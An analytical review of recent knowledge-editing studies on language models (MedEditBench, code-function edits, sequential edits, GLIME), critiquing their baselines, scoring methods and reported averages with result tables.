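*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEditBench, a benchmark built from two collections of multiple-choice medical questions, the larger of which comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams. Each question has a written explanation of its answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model got right with the explanation and wrong without it. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, then used the explanations to write clinical cases that apply the fact, along with off-topic questions. The researchers kept the cases that the original model got wrong and the off-topic questions that it got right.

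Because of how the questions were selected, the unedited model scores 0% on the edited questions and the clinical cases, and 100% on the off-topic questions, which measure retention. After an edit, the model writes out its reasoning and chooses an option. Chen and colleagues shuffled the options of the edited questions so that memorising the letter of the correct answer wouldn't help.

The table shows results, in percent, on the larger collection for single edits that insert only the right answer. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, and AnyEdit splits a long edit target into chunks.

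| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, edited question | Clinical case | Retention | Qwen2.5-7B, edited question | Clinical case | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 77.0 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 19.3 | 56.0 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 57.0 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.6 | 25.5 | 78.9 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 83.0 |
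| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no method is good enough for medicine. On Llama, accuracy falls by at most 13 points from the edited question to the clinical case, but it was already low on the edited question. Picking one of four options at random gives 25%, so an edit that only disrupts the model's answers can look like a partial success.

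GRACE's results on Qwen suggest that the 0% baseline is too low. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two longer texts as the edit target, and GRACE scored exactly 23%, 32% and 69% all three times. Its stored entries probably never took effect, and because GRACE leaves the weights alone, these would then be the unedited model's scores on a second attempt. Shuffled options or a slightly different prompt could change that many answers. If the entries had no effect, the real baseline for clinical cases on Qwen is about 32%, and only LoRA and AlphaEdit beat it.

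Reasoning before answering also made some edits fail. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer at once, it got 52.8% of the edited questions right after ROME edits and 62.3% after AlphaEdit edits. When it reasoned first, it got 32.7% and 43.9%. In one example, a MEMIT edit replaces the answer "Amalgam" with "Gold", but the edited model's reasoning still favors amalgam and contradicts itself. LoRA edits, however, did better with reasoning, and beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted with synthetic documents persisted through longer reasoning.

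### Inserting reasons along with the answer

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to using the bare answer as the edit target. Instead, they give the model the question, the right answer and the explanation, have it write a step-by-step rationale, and use that rationale as the target. The average of the three scores rose by 7.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 11.3 on a smaller Llama model and 6.3 on Qwen.

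The table compares bare answers with rationales on Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, the model gives only its final choice.

| Method | Edited question | Clinical case | Clinical case, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 → 66.5 | 41.6 → 50.3 | 22.0 → 25.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 → 52.8 | 29.6 → 44.7 | 25.2 → 27.7 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 → 52.0 | 25.2 → 36.4 | 21.4 → 30.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 → 58.4 | 31.2 → 36.6 | 25.2 → 23.3 |

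The gain is larger on the edited question than on the clinical case, and without written reasoning the clinical scores stay close to guessing. Perhaps the model can use the new fact only when it writes out its reasoning, in which case the rationale did help. But the rationale also closely resembles the response the test asks for, which is reasoning followed by an answer. It goes through the options in steps, rejects the wrong ones and ends with the answer.

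The content overlaps too, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the clinical cases from the same explanations that the rationales draw on. A rationale can therefore supply facts that a case requires and a bare answer leaves out. Chen and colleagues also tried the explanation as the edit target, which helps separate content from format. With ROME, this raised the clinical score from 29.6% to 40.3%, about 70% of the gain from a rationale. With LoRA, the explanation gave about half of the rationale's gain. So a good part of the improvement seems to come from inserting more medical knowledge, which is useful but differs from learning one fact more deeply.

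Whether the model writes its own rationale doesn't seem to matter much, since rationales by DeepSeek-V3 gave a higher average in five of six comparisons. A better test of the format's effect would be to insert rationales about *other* questions and measure how far the scores still rise.

One of the benchmark's measures of interpretability also can't distinguish understanding from memorization. It counts the words that the edited model's reasoning shares with the inserted text, so a model that recited the rationale from memory would get the top score.

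### Programs that have to run

Edits to code models can be checked by running tests on the programs the models write, rather than by matching text. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, edited models to use altered versions of Python functions. They invented 140 altered functions, so no model could have seen them in training. Some functions got a new name, an extra argument or a different order of arguments, and others returned a different type of result. For example, `math.sqrt(n)` returned a tuple, so a program had to use `math.sqrt(n)[0]` to get the number.

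They tested seven editing methods on three code models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote five programs per problem, and the programs ran in an environment containing the altered functions. Compiles@5 is the chance that at least one of the five passes a check of its syntax and function calls. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one passes all the tests.

A program can pass without using the altered function. After a PMET edit to `math.sqrt`, one model added up a number's odd factors by trying every integer up to that number, which is slow but needs no square root. Chhetri and colleagues call this a workaround. To count workarounds fairly, they considered only problems where the unedited model had used the function, and split the edited model's passes into workarounds and successful adoptions.

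These are the results for single edits to CodeLlama, in percent. FT-L is constrained fine-tuning, A-GRACE adds a trained encoder to GRACE, and MALMEN is a hypernetwork.

| Method | Compiles@5 | Pass@5 | Pass@5, unrelated problems | Adoption | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 76 | 63 | 88 | 17 | 23 |
| GRACE | 74 | 64 | 92 | 13 | 28 |
| A-GRACE | 75 | 62 | 90 | 17 | 26 |
| MALMEN | 71 | 44 | 68 | 11 | 17 |
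| MEMIT | 50 | 26 | 37 | 10 | 6 |
| PMET | 62 | 32 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| ROME | 66 | 35 | 45 | 9 | 17 |

The unedited model scores 100% in the first three columns. Even with the best methods, the model adopted the altered function in only about one problem in six. MEMIT's 26% is weak evidence of whether the model learned the function, because a single edit also reduced the model's score on unrelated problems to 37%.

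Chhetri and colleagues then asked whether programs fail by not compiling or by giving wrong results. They write Pass@5 as $P = CQ$, where $C$ is Compiles@5 and $Q$ is the chance of passing given that something compiles. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after the edit, the part of the loss due to compilation is

$$\phi_C = (C_1 - C_0)\,\frac{Q_0 + Q_1}{2}.$$

For FT-L in the table, $C$ falls from 1 to 0.76 and $Q$ from 1 to 0.83, so $\phi_C$ is −0.22 out of a total loss of 0.37. Averaged over the three models, compilation accounts for 60% of FT-L's loss on problems with the altered function and 6% on unrelated problems. Chhetri and colleagues infer that edited models write more structurally broken code for the altered functions.

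That inference is doubtful because the compilation check also rejects outdated calls. In the paper's example, `bin` now requires a second argument, but the model still wrote `bin(n)` after edits by four of the methods. The syntax is valid, and the program fails because the model hadn't learned the change.

The study also lacks a crucial baseline, the unedited models' scores in the altered environment. Their reported perfect scores must refer to the original functions, since the altered environment would reject some of their calls. In the altered environment, the unedited models might well score about as high as FT-L and GRACE, because workarounds and calls that the change left valid would still pass.

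In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Chhetri and colleagues wrote ten problems that no workaround can solve, two for each of five changed functions. The best Pass@5 for any method on any model was 20%, compared with 40% to 80% before editing. One of the five changes only adds an optional argument, so a model could solve that function's two problems with the old call and score 20% without learning any of the changes. Ten problems are too few for firm conclusions, but the results give no clear evidence that any edit worked.

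Chhetri and colleagues also do not report whether the models solved the problems used to make the edits. Some failures may therefore come from edits that did not work at all, rather than from facts the models learned too narrowly.

### What a thousand edits do

Most of these tests use a fresh copy of the model for each edit, but a model in use would receive a stream of updates. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in the same model and tested it at the end. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, in percent, under the usual scoring with teacher forcing and under WILD.

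| Method | Efficacy, usual scoring | Efficacy, WILD | Locality, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| WISE | 80.2 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 37.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Over three models, FT-M averaged 40.5% efficacy under WILD. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but their table gives that figure only if FT-M is included, and without it the average is below 3%. FT-M was hardly a success either, because the models lost nearly all of their answers to unrelated questions. Apart from GRACE, which preserved all of those answers, the methods averaged about 4% on locality.

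Yang and colleagues also tracked the decline by using MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20 and retesting every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch initially worked well but then declined sharply, and later batches worked less well from the start. Later edits evidently damaged facts that the model could state at first, so an edit that fails at the end of the series may have worked earlier.

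Larger batches did not help every method. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts at once, but FT-M did best with one fact at a time. Neither method reached 30% after 1,000 edits with any batch size in this comparison, which used Llama-3-8b.

In the code study, MEMIT scored zero on every measure for all three models after a series of edits. On CodeQwen, PMET scored 100% on Compiles@5 but 0% on Pass@5, because the edited model repeatedly wrote "defdefdef", which Python can accept as a variable name. Anyone choosing a model by its syntax score alone would therefore have picked one that could no longer write working code.

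### Telling damage from ignorance

A model that has collapsed fails every test, so asking it a clinical question can't show whether it learned a particular fact. After 50 medical edits with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.9% to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the edited Llama models wrote unreadable text such as random punctuation.

Standard benchmarks can also fail to detect damage from editing. After 100 medical edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.6%, but its accuracy on the health subjects in MMLU fell by 28.3 points. Researchers therefore need to test unedited facts from the same field, in the same format as the edited ones. If the model does equally badly on both, the edit may not be the cause.

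*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that interference builds up over a series of edits while success and locality scores remain good. Measuring uncertainty could therefore reveal the interference before the model gives wrong answers. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on tasks requiring semantic understanding, editing tends to raise accuracy more than it raises the probabilities of the predicted tokens. Neither result shows whether a particular fact is missing, because low confidence could come from a weak edit or from wider damage.

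Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a local edit can spread along fragile directions in the model's internal representations until reasoning collapses. ROME's formula shows one way this could happen. The share of an edit that another key receives depends on $C^{-1}$, which magnifies directions in which ordinary keys vary little. Suppose $C$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edited key is $(1, 0.1)$. A key of $(0, 0.3)$ then receives 1.5 times the change meant for the edited key. Each edit adds more such changes.

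In their experiments, weight editing consistently damaged core abilities, and a simple retrieval system beat every weight-editing method in every condition. This is a good practical argument for retrieval, but as with MeLLo, retrieval's success isn't evidence that the model learned the facts.

Keeping a model up to date would take far more than a thousand edits. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, introduced WikiBigEdit, which has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata. They compared editing with retrieval and continued fine-tuning, the main alternatives at that scale. The benchmark grows automatically as Wikidata changes, so researchers can test a method on facts that didn't exist when its designers tuned it. Using real changes also avoids having to decide what else would be true if a false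 fact were true. However, a change to Wikidata may only record something that was already true, and the model may already have learned it.

### Whether newer methods report stricter scores

Stricter scoring can reverse the ranking of editing methods. Jung and colleagues compared their own method, GLIME, with AlphaEdit on the corrected MQuAKE, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit scored 98.6% and GLIME 95.8%. When the model wrote its own answers, GLIME scored 77.2% and AlphaEdit 20.1%.

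GLIME fine-tunes the model on each new fact and on a few earlier ones, and removes the parts of each update that overlap with earlier updates. It also trains on pairs of replies to ordinary requests that have nothing to do with the edits. For a request $u$ with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log P(y^+\mid u) - \log P(y^-\mid u)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This term is small when the model strongly prefers the better reply.

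Jung and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the edits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME scored 63.3% on multiple-choice questions that list the old answer beside the new one, compared with 43.4% for AlphaEdit. On multi-hop questions, GLIME scored 18.4% and AlphaEdit 7.9%. GLIME's scores also stayed much more stable over 5,000 zsRE edits, while AlphaEdit's dropped sharply after about 3,000.

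The multiple-choice gain may have little to do with learning the facts more deeply. Without the pairs of ordinary replies, GLIME's efficacy fell only from 83.0% to 82.6%, but its multiple-choice score fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Those pairs contain no information about the edited facts. They probably preserved the model's ability to follow the question format, though the model may instead have gone back to choosing the old answers without them. The share of replies that named a valid option would help distinguish these explanations.

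Even this unusually thorough evaluation summarizes its results too favorably. The table gives GLIME an overall average of 70.0% on Llama, which includes the teacher-forced scores and, judging from the other columns, leaves out the multi-hop score. Averaging only the freely generated, multiple-choice and multi-hop scores gives 56.5% for GLIME and 36.8% for AlphaEdit. GLIME's lead is about as large as before, but both methods look much further from solving the problem.
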